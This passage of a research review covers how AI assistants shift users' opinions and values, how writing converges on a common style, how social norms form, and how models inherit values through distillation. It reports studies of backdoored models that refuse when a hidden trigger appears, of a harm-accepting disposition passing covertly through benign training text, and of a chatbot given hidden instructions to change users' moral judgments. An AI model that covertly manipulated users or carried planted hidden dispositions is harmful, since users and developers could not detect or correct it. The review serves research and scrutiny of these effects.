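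The comparison also does not show which part of the conversation mattered. People who talked to an assistant could hear new considerations, ask questions and put their own thoughts into words. They also spent a median of 3.7 minutes longer on the round. Talking to a friend or writing notes for ten minutes might have had the same effect.

The biggest limitation for entrenchment is that the researchers varied whether people talked to an assistant but not which considerations the assistant emphasised. They think the most likely cause of the shift is that leading models share the individualistic leanings of Western, educated populations. The three assistants moved people in almost the same direction, which fits that explanation. It would also fit a general tendency for people to become more self-focused when they think about a dilemma at length. A better test would compare two versions of the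 same assistant, one of which gives more space to the partner.

The assistants' behaviour was also not quite the default, because the researchers had told them not to make recommendations. An assistant without that instruction might be more opinionated and have a larger effect.

### Assistants with a deliberate slant

Researchers can be much more confident about what caused a change when they choose the direction of the slant themselves. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned that way, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards. Most of them did not notice the bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). Mor Naaman of Cornell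 Tech, one of the researchers, said that writing with the assistant "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

Naaman's group has since run two more large experiments on autocomplete, which Dolan describes. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some of them saw suggestions of about 24 words in favour of it, which they could accept by pressing a key. Afterwards they favoured testing by nearly half a point more, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. Even the 30 per cent or so who accepted no suggestions shifted, so people did not have to copy the words to be influenced. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing and shifted less. Rahman and colleagues also found that interaction had a larger effect than reading, and neither experiment shows why.

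The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, and fracking. The researchers recorded the 1,097 participants' opinions weeks in advance, so they could see individuals move towards the assistant's positions. Most people who saw the slanted suggestions thought they were reasonable and balanced, and denied being influenced by them.

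Warning participants about the bias did not help, Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The researchers told some before they wrote and others straight afterwards, and both groups' views shifted as much as those of people who were not told.

Another kind of warning partly worked. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 people talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short warning that the model was biased against their political party reduced its persuasive effect by 28 per cent. This may be because people resist an opponent more readily than a merely biased tool, and because it is easier to argue with a chatbot than with the next phrase suggested for one's own essay. Such a warning would not apply to an assistant that leans slightly towards careers,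 because that leaning does not put it on an opposing side.

### A chatbot that shifted moral judgments

Moral judgments are closer to values than opinions about fracking are. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong for *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. The participants read eight short accounts of wrongdoing, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, and rated each from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating they talked with a chatbot for five minutes.

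In half the conversations, the chatbot discussed the event under hidden instructions to change the person's rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. In the other half, it chatted about neutral subjects, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs.

When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and it was 4.7 about two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. The averages barely changed in the neutral conversations.

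The two-week result is weaker than the immediate one. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something again. To check for this, Teng and colleagues separated the control events that people had first rated high from those they had rated low. Right after the conversations, only the events that the chatbot had argued about had moved, so the immediate effect is convincing. Over the next two weeks, however, the high-rated control events fell too, and the low-rated ones rose slightly, while the ratings that the chatbot had changed stayed roughly the same. The gap between the two sets of events was therefore closing, although the researchers interpret the stability of the changed ratings as proof that the persuasion lasted. The check compares the first ratings with the second and the second with the third,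 so it is unclear how much of the gap remained at the end.

It is also doubtful that the participants' values changed. The chatbot's overall effect on their ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved was small at first and undetectable two weeks later. A change in someone's moral standards would probably affect both ratings, although the chatbot had instructions to influence only one.

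Participants found the persuasive and neutral chatbots equally likeable and convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. That evidence is indirect, because a person can notice that a chatbot is influencing them and still like it.

### Ordinary assistants and opinions

Two experiments tested whether an assistant influences people's opinions when it has no side to argue for. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 people in the UK to rate on an 11-point scale whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a control group recorded their views without AI.

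When the researchers told the model to argue that feminism had not gone far enough, people's opinions moved 0.96 points in that direction compared with the control group. When they told it to argue the opposite, opinions moved 0.38 points the other way. When they assigned no position, the model's default behaviour still moved opinions 0.37 points towards "not far enough", about two-fifths as far as when it was told to argue for that side.

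The model avoided seriously challenging the user in 98 per cent of the conversations where it had no assigned position. This habit had no detectable connection with how far users' opinions moved, but it was associated with how strongly they felt that the model agreed with them. A user can apparently move towards the model's view and still feel that the model confirmed their own.

Frantzi and colleagues tested only one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired. They acknowledge that there may be fewer well-known arguments for the "too far" side, and that some people may have given the answer they thought more respectable.

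Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, covered far more ground, with 4,088 Americans, 65 policy proposals and six models from different companies. Participants discussed proposals on subjects such as taxes, clean energy and the behaviour of chatbots, while a control group talked to the same models about travel. About 44 per cent of those who discussed policy said that the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political questions and 1.30 on the chatbot questions, on a scale from 0 to 10. (Some of that is the ordinary inconsistency of people who answer the same question twice.)

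The researchers compared these changes with the results of deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens read balanced briefings, question experts and discuss the issues in small groups. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction in both settings. This is a good argument against treating all influence from assistants as harmful, since people may change their minds because they learned something. The person with the job offer may have underestimated what the new salary would do for both partners.

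The deliberative polls narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, whereas the AI conversations left it about the same. Overall, opinions became slightly more spread out after the AI conversations, though not significantly more than in the control group. As in the values experiment, they shifted in the same direction without becoming more alike. Hewitt and colleagues found no reliable difference between the six models' effects, so switching to another company's assistant might not have changed the direction of the influence.

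### Persistence and repeated use

Some effects of AI conversations last for weeks. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots try to persuade UK adults on political issues. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained. Changes in value priorities can also last. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise, unrelated to AI, that encouraged people to care more about others and still had a detectable effect four weeks later. Both interventions, however, were designed to change people's minds.

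There is much less evidence on ordinary assistants. The two opinion experiments measured people only around the time of the conversation, and the shift in value priorities had mostly disappeared by the next task. The effect of an argument may last longer than that of a change of emphasis, because an argument gives people a reason they can remember.

How much of each shift survives until the next conversation makes a large difference to what repeated use would do. Suppose that every conversation moves a person by an amount s, and that a fraction r of the accumulated shift is left when the next one begins. Just after each conversation, the total shift then settles at:

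s / (1 − r)

If none of a conversation's effect survives until the next one, a person's views have shifted no further after a thousand conversations than after one. If 40 per cent survives, the total levels off at about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. If the person uses the assistant daily and the effect declines steadily to 40 per cent over a month, r, the share that survives from one conversation to the next, is about 0.97, and the total is about 33 times the single effect. That last figure is implausible for most opinions, because people get used to an argument and measurement scales have upper limits. But it does show that we can infer little about the effect of habitual use from a single conversation.

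A brief shift in values could also matter without accumulating. Rahman and colleagues point out that the values active during a judgment predict a person's choice especially well, and people often consult an assistant while making a decision. Someone who accepts a job in a new city during such a shift will still be living there after their priorities return to normal. They may then come to value their career more because of the life they now lead. No experiment described here followed people long enough to observe this.

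Researchers have hardly tested the effects of repeated use over months. Dolan notes that it is unclear whether the autocomplete effect lasts for weeks or months, or grows with repeated exposure, and Rahman and colleagues call for studies of whether the shift towards personal focus recurs, weakens with familiarity or builds up. Teng and colleagues cite a longitudinal randomised trial of extended chatbot use by Fang and colleagues (2025), but it covered psychosocial effects, not moral or political views. To find out whether defaults change values, researchers would need to randomly assign people to assistants with different emphases, let them use these in daily life for months, and measure their priorities on days they had not used them.

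## Whether individual effects add up to a shared social norm

If assistants made many of their users a little more career-minded and the effect lasted, most people in that society would lean towards accepting a job offer. This would not necessarily amount to a social norm, because a norm also requires people to expect one another to accept.

### What a norm needs

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri holds that people follow a social norm on two conditions. They must believe that enough other people follow it, which she calls an empirical expectation, and that enough other people think everyone ought to follow it, a normative expectation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) classes morning tooth brushing as a common habit rather than a social norm, because nearly everyone does it but would carry on if their neighbours stopped.

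In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* (2014), Bicchieri uses the same idea to distinguish social norms from moral ones. A person can reasonably excuse not paying dues by saying that nobody else pays, but a soldier cannot excuse an atrocity by saying that all the other soldiers took part. People enforce social norms informally, through praise, gossip, ridicule and exclusion.

Couples might move for the better-paid job because each couple wants to, which would make moving a common habit. They might move because they believe that everyone in their position does. Or they might move because they also believe that friends and employers would think less of them for staying. Only the last case is a full social norm. The behaviour looks the same in all three, so a researcher would have to ask people what they think others do and what they think others approve of.

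This makes it easier in one way for assistants to create a norm, because people's private values need not change. Bicchieri reports that people's behaviour follows what they think their group believes more reliably than it follows their own convictions. The two can differ a lot. In a survey described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would be. Similarly, someone who reads four paragraphs about the career might take them as a sign of what sensible people care about, even if their own priorities return to normal by the evening.

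Conversations with an assistant are private, which also makes it harder for their individual effects to add up to a shared norm. Users don't see what the assistant told their neighbours, and neither do their employers. Advice can change what people expect of one another only once it appears in something others can see, such as a couple's decision to move or a post explaining it. Most of the evidence about whole populations therefore comes from writing.

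### How many people it takes to overturn a convention

A committed minority can move a group to a new norm without first winning over a majority one person at a time. In a 2018 experiment published in *Science*, Damon Centola and colleagues put people into online groups of 20 to 30 and repeatedly paired them to name a face in a photograph. Partners earned money if they chose the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people instructed to always use the same alternative. The group usually switched to the alternative when these committed members made up about a quarter of it or more, but kept the old name when they made up less.

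An assistant resembles a committed minority in some respects. It takes part in a great many conversations, and one user's disagreement doesn't change what it tells the next. If a committed minority could always change a norm once it made up a quarter of a group, a widely used assistant might already have passed that threshold.

It would be a large leap from an experiment on naming faces to a career-first norm. The participants earned money only by matching one another and had no reason to prefer one name, whereas a couple may care a great deal about where they live. Participants also treated the committed members as fellow players, but people may not count an assistant's answer as evidence of what other people do. The threshold in the researchers' model depends on how much past experience people take into account, so there is no reason to expect exactly a quarter elsewhere. The experiment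 does show that a convention can look stable until shortly before it collapses. The same process that might entrench a career-first norm could also let a determined minority overturn it.

### Accepting the default to save effort

Assistants could also make people's output more alike without changing anyone's preferences. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) presents a mathematical model of people who know what they want but find it tiresome to explain.

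Each user has a preference θ, which is a point on a line. For someone writing to an employer about the job offer, it could be how much the letter should stress ambition. Preferences follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The assistant knows the curve but not the individual, so its default output is μ. The user can tell it more through longer prompts, further messages or edits, and it then combines what it has learned with the average:

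output = (1 − w) · s + w · μ

Here s is what the user manages to convey, which is correct on average but imprecise, and w is the weight that stays on the default. A user who explains nothing has w = 1. Explaining more brings w closer to 0. The user chooses w to make this total as small as possible:

loss = w(1 − w)σ² + w²(θ − μ)² − (λ/2) · ln w

The first two terms are the expected squared gap between the output and what the user wanted. The last term is the cost of explaining, which is zero at w = 1 and grows without limit as w approaches 0. A larger λ raises this cost. The user can also do the task alone, which gives exactly the right result at a fixed cost Γ.

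With σ, λ and Γ all set to 1, the equations divide users into three groups:

- About 61 per cent are within 0.87 standard deviations of the average. They accept the default, because explaining would cost them more than it gained.
- About 24 per cent are between 0.87 and 1.45 standard deviations away. They explain themselves, but only partly. Someone 1.2 standard deviations from the average gets a result that is, on average, 0.75 away.
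- About 15 per cent are further out than that, and do the task themselves.

The variance of what people produce falls by a little over a quarter, though nobody's preferences have changed.

Users with slight preferences give up the most. Someone 0.8 standard deviations from the average accepts the default, which leaves a squared gap of 0.64 between what they wanted and what they get, whereas someone at 1.2 explains what they want and reduces their squared gap to about 0.44. A writer who would have stressed ambition a little less than average lets the assistant's version stand, while one with strong views rewrites it or starts again.

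The discussion so far has assumed that the default matches the population's average. Castro and colleagues also consider an assistant whose default is to one side of that average. They find that the average output shifts in the same direction, but by less than the assistant's bias, because some users correct for it. If explaining or working alone takes almost no effort, the effect disappears. If both take a lot of effort, the whole bias passes into what people produce.

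A small bias of this kind hardly affects users' average satisfaction. Slightly fewer than half of them gain, because the default has moved closer to what they want, and their gains nearly cancel out the others' losses. A developer that monitors only overall satisfaction could easily miss the bias. Making the assistant avoid unusual outputs, by contrast, helps typical users a little and hurts unusual ones a lot.

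The model can also run for many rounds, with each new assistant learning from the output of the last. If everyone has to use the assistant, variety shrinks with each round, and if it reaches zero it cannot recover. The output may also cluster around a few points, because the assistant wrongly treats a user's effort to explain as confirmation that they belong to the nearest cluster.

In some simulations, variety falls but later recovers if people can stop using the assistant. When the assistant becomes too uniform, the most unusual users give up on it and do their own work. That work enters the next round of training, which makes the assistant useful to them again, so they return and the cycle restarts.

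The model has one dimension of preference and assumes that everyone faces the same costs. It also assumes that users know what they want and what the default will be, which matters more for the job offer. People often ask for advice because they don't know how to weigh the career against the relationship, so they have no clear preference to guide them in correcting the default. The model may therefore understate how much a default influences advice.

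Preferences stay fixed in the model, so it cannot show that anyone comes to value careers more. It also leaves out what people believe about one another. But readers see only the output, and if they assume it reflects what the writers really think, they will overestimate how much people agree, much as the landlords misjudged other landlords.

### Convergence in style

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) is the largest study of what people have actually written, covering more than 880,000 texts. To look for a change over time, the researchers used 318,490 Reddit stories, 379,583 local news articles and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. For each month from January 2018, they measured how much the texts differed in features such as range of vocabulary and sentence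 structure.

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, variety declined steadily in all three collections. The timing alone is not strong evidence that AI caused the decline, because variety in the abstracts was already falling and only the news articles showed a sudden drop at the release. The researchers therefore also tested whether the share of AI-written text in earlier months helped predict later changes in variety. It did for the stories and the abstracts, but not for the news articles. The result for the stories could be fragile, because that test looked back 20 months and used only 83 monthly observations.

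A controlled test strengthens the case. The researchers had three older models, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro, polish 1,000 stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. They report that this reduced variety in writing complexity by 21 to 50 per cent. There were exceptions, such as when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of the abstracts and variety went up.

According to the journal's press release (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2026), this happens "without changing the overall meaning". The evidence for that comes from the controlled rewrites, where 87 per cent of the similarity scores between original and rewritten texts were above 0.95. It does not cover the stories and articles people published after 2022, because nobody knows what they would have written without AI.

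Polishing also changed who the writers seemed to be. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict authors' traits from their original texts, then tested them on the polished versions. Accuracy fell by about six percentage points on average, and the errors were systematic. The programs more often misclassified the writers as older, as having stronger moral concerns and, in US Congress speeches, as Democrats. A reader could make the same mistake and interpret shared phrasing as agreement.

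The common style also seems closer to how some groups write than to how others do. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha on writers in India and the United States, in which AI suggestions moved the Indian participants towards Western ways of writing and removed some cultural nuance. If this happened widely, Indian writing would lose variety while American writing changed little.

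Some of this style may be reaching people who don't use assistants. Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) describes research at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development on 740,249 hours of content, which found that words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", had become more common in conversation. Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study of 880,000 texts, told Axios that people who don't use AI are starting to write like it because they want to sound influential. His study did not identify non-users, so this is his interpretation. If he is right, people are copying writing they believe is successful, so they have at least an empirical expectation. There is no sign yet that anyone disapproves of people who don't use these words.

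### Convergence in topics and factual claims

There is less evidence on what people write about. Castro and colleagues describe an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which AI assistance made short stories more creative but more similar to one another. Abdulhai and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues, who found that AI use increases individual researchers' output and citations but narrows the range of topics that scientists study collectively. The narrowing could happen without AI defaults steering scientists' choice of topics, for example if AI tools work best in fields that already have plenty of data.

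For factual claims, the best evidence concerns what assistants tell people. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, led from the University of Copenhagen, compared 27 language models with a web search on 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They asked about each topic in 200 different ways, which produced 1.7 million responses. A program split these into 70 million separate claims and grouped the ones that meant the same thing. The researchers then used a measure that ecologists apply to species:

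D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. D would be 100 if a model made 100 different claims equally often, but much closer to ten if it usually repeated ten of them.

Every model scored below the search baseline of up to 40 pages of Google results for each topic. GPT-5, the most varied model, averaged 2,621, while the search baseline averaged at least 3,110, or 18.7 per cent more. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) reverses the comparison and reports that GPT-5's information was at least 18.7 per cent less varied, but the same figures give a difference of about 16 per cent.

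Newer models gave more varied answers than older ones in every family except Qwen. GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3 showed the largest increases over their predecessors. This is evidence against the idea that models will inevitably become more uniform as AI-written text accumulates, though the period covers only about three years. Letting a model use search results also increased variety considerably, but larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones. For five of the eight countries the researchers checked, the models' claims matched the English-language Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one.

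Even when newer models give a wider range of answers than older ones, that range can still be narrow. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, find that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones.

The comparison with search is about what a whole population could come across. Few people read 40 web pages on a topic or ask the same question in 200 ways, so an individual might learn as much from one good answer as from two web pages. The risk is that everyone's answer contains the same things. Even answers that make different claims may emphasize the same things.

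### Convergence in positions and values

To study what people argue, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, a question close to the job offer. A control group of 45 wrote without AI, and the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. The researchers separated the people who had it generate much of their text from those who used it lightly, for example to look things up.

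The share of essays that took no side was about 69 per cent higher among heavy users than in the control group, while light users' essays resembled those of the control group. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them. Because people chose how heavily to rely on the assistant, those with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write. The assistant's habit of setting out both sides could also have replaced opinions that people did hold, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

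A second test avoids that problem. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote and revised in 2021, before ChatGPT. The researchers gave the first drafts to three newer models and compared the models' revisions with the students' own. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, even when told to correct only the grammar. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

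This seems to contradict the finding that polishing preserves meaning, but the two studies used different models and asked different questions. A similarity score for a whole text can stay high when the meaning of one clause is reversed, because the text is still about self-driving cars. Abdulhai and colleagues used a stricter test, comparing the models' changes with the writers' own later revisions. Polishing probably keeps the subject and most of the content but sometimes alters the writer's position.

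The evidence closest to values in real use comes from peer review. A detection program classified 21 per cent of the 75,000 reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, as AI-generated. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and AI-generated reviews of the same work, using about 9,000 papers that had one of each. The AI-generated reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13, and applied different standards. The human reviews were 32 per cent more likely to praise a paper's clarity, while the AI-generated ones were 136 per cent more likely to comment on reproducibility.

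Reviewers' criteria affect which papers a conference accepts, and authors learn from reviews which criteria to meet next time. An AI assistant's default emphasis could become a professional norm this way even if no reviewer's own standards changed. The researchers did not test whether authors have started writing for the new criteria, or whether people who review without AI have adopted them.

No study of this kind has yet shown that the spread of assistants makes people's values more alike. According to USC Dornsife, researchers from the group behind the study of 880,000 texts argue that perspectives and ways of reasoning are becoming uniform too, but they offer no measurement of anyone's values. Rahman and colleagues measured values and detected no convergence.

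### Avoiding the sound of AI

Once people can recognise a default, some start to avoid it. In a 2025 analysis of scientific abstracts, Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta found that "delve" and several other words associated with ChatGPT became markedly less common soon after people pointed them out in early 2024. Some authors may have stopped using AI, or they may have kept using it and removed the words that gave it away.

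This reaction fits Bicchieri's account of a norm better than any of the evidence for convergence does. An author who deletes "delve" expects readers to think less of a text that sounds like AI, but has nothing against the word itself. Peer reviewers have a similar reason to hide their use of AI. ICLR forbids AI-generated reviews, and senior researchers in the field can see who wrote each review.

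Other people avoid assistants altogether. Twelve of the 55 people who could use one for the essay about money and happiness declined to have it write any of their text. In the model by Castro and colleagues, people who stop using assistants keep variety from disappearing. Heavy users' satisfaction suggests that many others will keep using them, even when they notice that the writing doesn't sound like them.

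People also avoid only what they notice. Geng and Trotta found that "significant", a much less conspicuous word that ChatGPT also favours, kept becoming more common. Someone who has used an assistant to write to their partner about the job offer might replace every phrase that sounds artificial but keep the order in which the assistant put the reasons and the length it gave them.

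## How other developers' models come to share the same defaults

Someone who doubts how an assistant ordered the reasons for taking a job can ask another company's assistant. But if both assistants lean the same way, the second opinion is not a useful check, and the user may take their agreement as a sign that the advice is sound.

### Four causes of agreement

Developers collect much of the same web text, and some use the same public preference datasets, so their models can acquire the same leaning independently. If that happens, a company that changes its own model will not remove the leaning from its rivals' models.

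A developer can also distil a rival's model. If the distilled model picks up the rival's priorities, a later correction by the rival might also spread through distillation.

A company that builds its product on another firm's open model, which anyone can download and modify, starts with that model's leanings. The reward models built on Llama and Gemma suggest that further training may not remove those leanings.

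Developers can also adopt rules similar to those a rival has published, though there is little public evidence of this. The nearest example may be the goal of making models helpful, honest and harmless, which Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang et al., 2025) describes it as a standard principle of training. But sharing this broad goal does not show that any developer copied a rival's policy on giving advice.

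Similar answers alone cannot show which of these happened. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify a model's teacher from its writing. They trained copies of GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, on text from five larger models, so they knew the right answer in each case. Comparing the overall similarity of a student's writing to each candidate's was hardly better than guessing. Comparing patterns of grammar, such as typical sequences of nouns and verbs, identified the right teacher roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. Outside the laboratory, the real teacher might not be on the list of candidates.

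A model's own account of its origins is unreliable too. DeepSeek's assistant sometimes called itself GPT-4, which led some people to suspect that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told a Qwen model that it was GPT and had it write training text that never mentioned GPT. A Gemma model trained on 100,000 examples of that text then ranked GPT as its most likely identity, although its teacher was Qwen.

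### Evidence that companies copy

Records of who collected which answers are better evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other technical records. It also says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

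The three companies mainly wanted skills, especially coding, reasoning and using software tools. DeepSeek collected much less than the other two, but its requests had more to do with values. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, as a reward model would, which could bring Claude's preferences into DeepSeek's training. DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions on subjects such as dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks the purpose was to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek used Claude's writing ability to instil a priority of its own.

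Anthropic has an interest in this dispute, since it competes with these companies and cites their conduct as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. However, Chinese documents also describe distillation from American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. These cases show that the practice is widespread, but they do not confirm Anthropic's claims about the fraudulent accounts.

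In September 2026 the US government accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of "aggressive, malicious and targeted" distillation, according to China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and said distillation was a common practice. Distillation is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' output to train competing models. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

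American companies also borrow from Chinese ones. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry says that some US companies have disclosed distilling many Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open models. Building on an open model could carry over more of its values than distillation does, because the product starts from the whole network rather than a selection of its answers.

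### Do values travel with skills?

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) tested whether a developer that copies only a teacher model's answers about code and physics also copies its values. They gave the same teacher opposite dispositions and had each version teach students about science.

The researchers trained one version of the teacher to accept a risk of harm to people and another to avoid it, using 22 first-person scenarios that each ended in a decision. They also kept the original model and trained a control version on scenarios unrelated to safety. They made all four versions for two teachers, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Mistral's Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

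They measured the dispositions with ManagerBench, in which a model must choose between achieving an operational goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The original Qwen teacher avoided harm in 51 per cent of scenarios, the harm-accepting version in 25 per cent and the harm-avoiding version in 56 per cent. For Mistral, the figures were 37, 21 and 48 per cent. The training did not significantly change the teachers' scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the control versions behaved much like the originals.

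The teachers then answered questions from a pool of 16,364 on science and related subjects. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that all four versions had answered correctly at least once. For each question, they took one correct answer each from the original, harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers. The three sets of training text therefore covered the same questions and contained no harmful requests or refusals. They resemble the reasoning material that the Chinese developers allegedly wanted from Claude.

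Three small models learned from each set: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral's Ministral-8B and IBM's Granite-4.1-8B. With Qwen as the teacher, all three improved on the subject tests and moved towards their teacher's disposition. The Qwen2.5 student avoided harm in 31 per cent of scenarios after learning from the harm-accepting teacher, 46 per cent after learning from the original and 59 per cent after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite, the figures were 28, 45 and 52 per cent. The Qwen2.5 students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers differed by 28 percentage points, nearly as much as the teachers themselves, which differed by 31.

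The students of the harm-avoiding teacher also became less willing to pursue their goal when only property was at risk, so they seem to have learned to favour caution over completing the task, not just to give more weight to people's safety. The teacher's disposition had no consistent effect on whether students refused harmful requests, so it did not make them safer or less safe in general.

Transfer from the Mistral teachers was weaker. Ministral followed the expected order, but with smaller differences. Qwen2.5 avoided more harm after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher than from the harm-accepting one, but its results with the original teacher did not consistently fall between the two. The three Granite students hardly differed. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause, but a weaker contrast between the teachers is probably not the main reason, because the two Mistral teachers were 27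 points apart, almost as far as the Qwen ones.

The researchers then looked for the parts of the Qwen teachers' answers that transmitted the disposition. At about 2 per cent of positions in the text, the two teachers would have chosen different next words, often ordinary ones such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these positions out of training reduced the gap between the students by 28 per cent for Qwen2.5 and 64 per cent for Granite, compared with leaving out the same number of other positions. A gap remained when a different model paraphrased every answer. A developer reading the training text would be unlikely to notice anything wrong with it.

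In a further test, the students wrote their own answers and the teacher only scored them. Students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than students of the harm-avoiding one, by 7 points for Qwen2.5 and 9 for Granite. This result is only loosely relevant to DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude as a grader, because the scores came from the teacher's probabilities for each piece of text and contained far more information than a grade.

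Later safety training only partly corrected the students. Training on general safety preferences raised harm avoidance from 28 to 66 per cent in the Granite student of the harm-accepting teacher, while the original teacher's Granite student reached 73 per cent with the same training. The corresponding Qwen2.5 students scored 39 and 52 per cent, nearly as far apart as before.

Tang and Yen instilled these dispositions deliberately, and the student models were much smaller than a leading assistant, so it is uncertain whether a mild preference for careers over relationships would transfer as well. But the experiment undermines the assumption that a company can copy a rival model's reasoning without copying any of its priorities.

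Other work has found transfer similar to that in *Imprinting*. In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through unrelated text, and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that a preference for bears can pass between small models of different families.

Some traits are much less likely to survive distillation. In Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues' *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), one set of teacher models had learned to refuse any request that contained a hidden trigger, such as a particular combination of words, and did so at least 99 per cent of the time. Students trained on these teachers' ordinary text refused no more than 3 per cent of the time. By contrast, students trained on other teachers' answers to questions unrelated to a science test improved on that test by an average of 4.8 percentage points when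 the teachers had been trained for it.

Mansurov and colleagues attribute the difference to how often each trait affects the teacher's output. Knowledge of a subject changes the teacher's word choices in many places, whereas a triggered refusal changes nothing until the trigger appears. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of just its text, they refused up to 85.5 per cent of the triggered requests. A company that collects answers from a rival's public service usually gets only the text.

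The experiment used teachers and students from the same model families, and it tested knowledge rather than values. Still, the explanation suggests which values are likely to spread. A general habit of putting achievement before connection might reach a competitor's model through distillation, because it could affect many kinds of answers. A rule that applied only to couples with job offers in different cities probably would not spread unless the competitor asked about such couples.

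### American answers from Chinese models

If models that learn skills from other models also pick up their values, Chinese models that learned from American ones should share some of their moral leanings. Haslett and colleagues used two surveys to compare ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from the two countries. One survey had 36 statements about morality, including one on whether children should learn loyalty to their country. In the other, respondents rated how justifiable 19 actions were, including divorce and euthanasia. Each model answered 20 times under each set of conditions, though some refused certain questions in the second survey.

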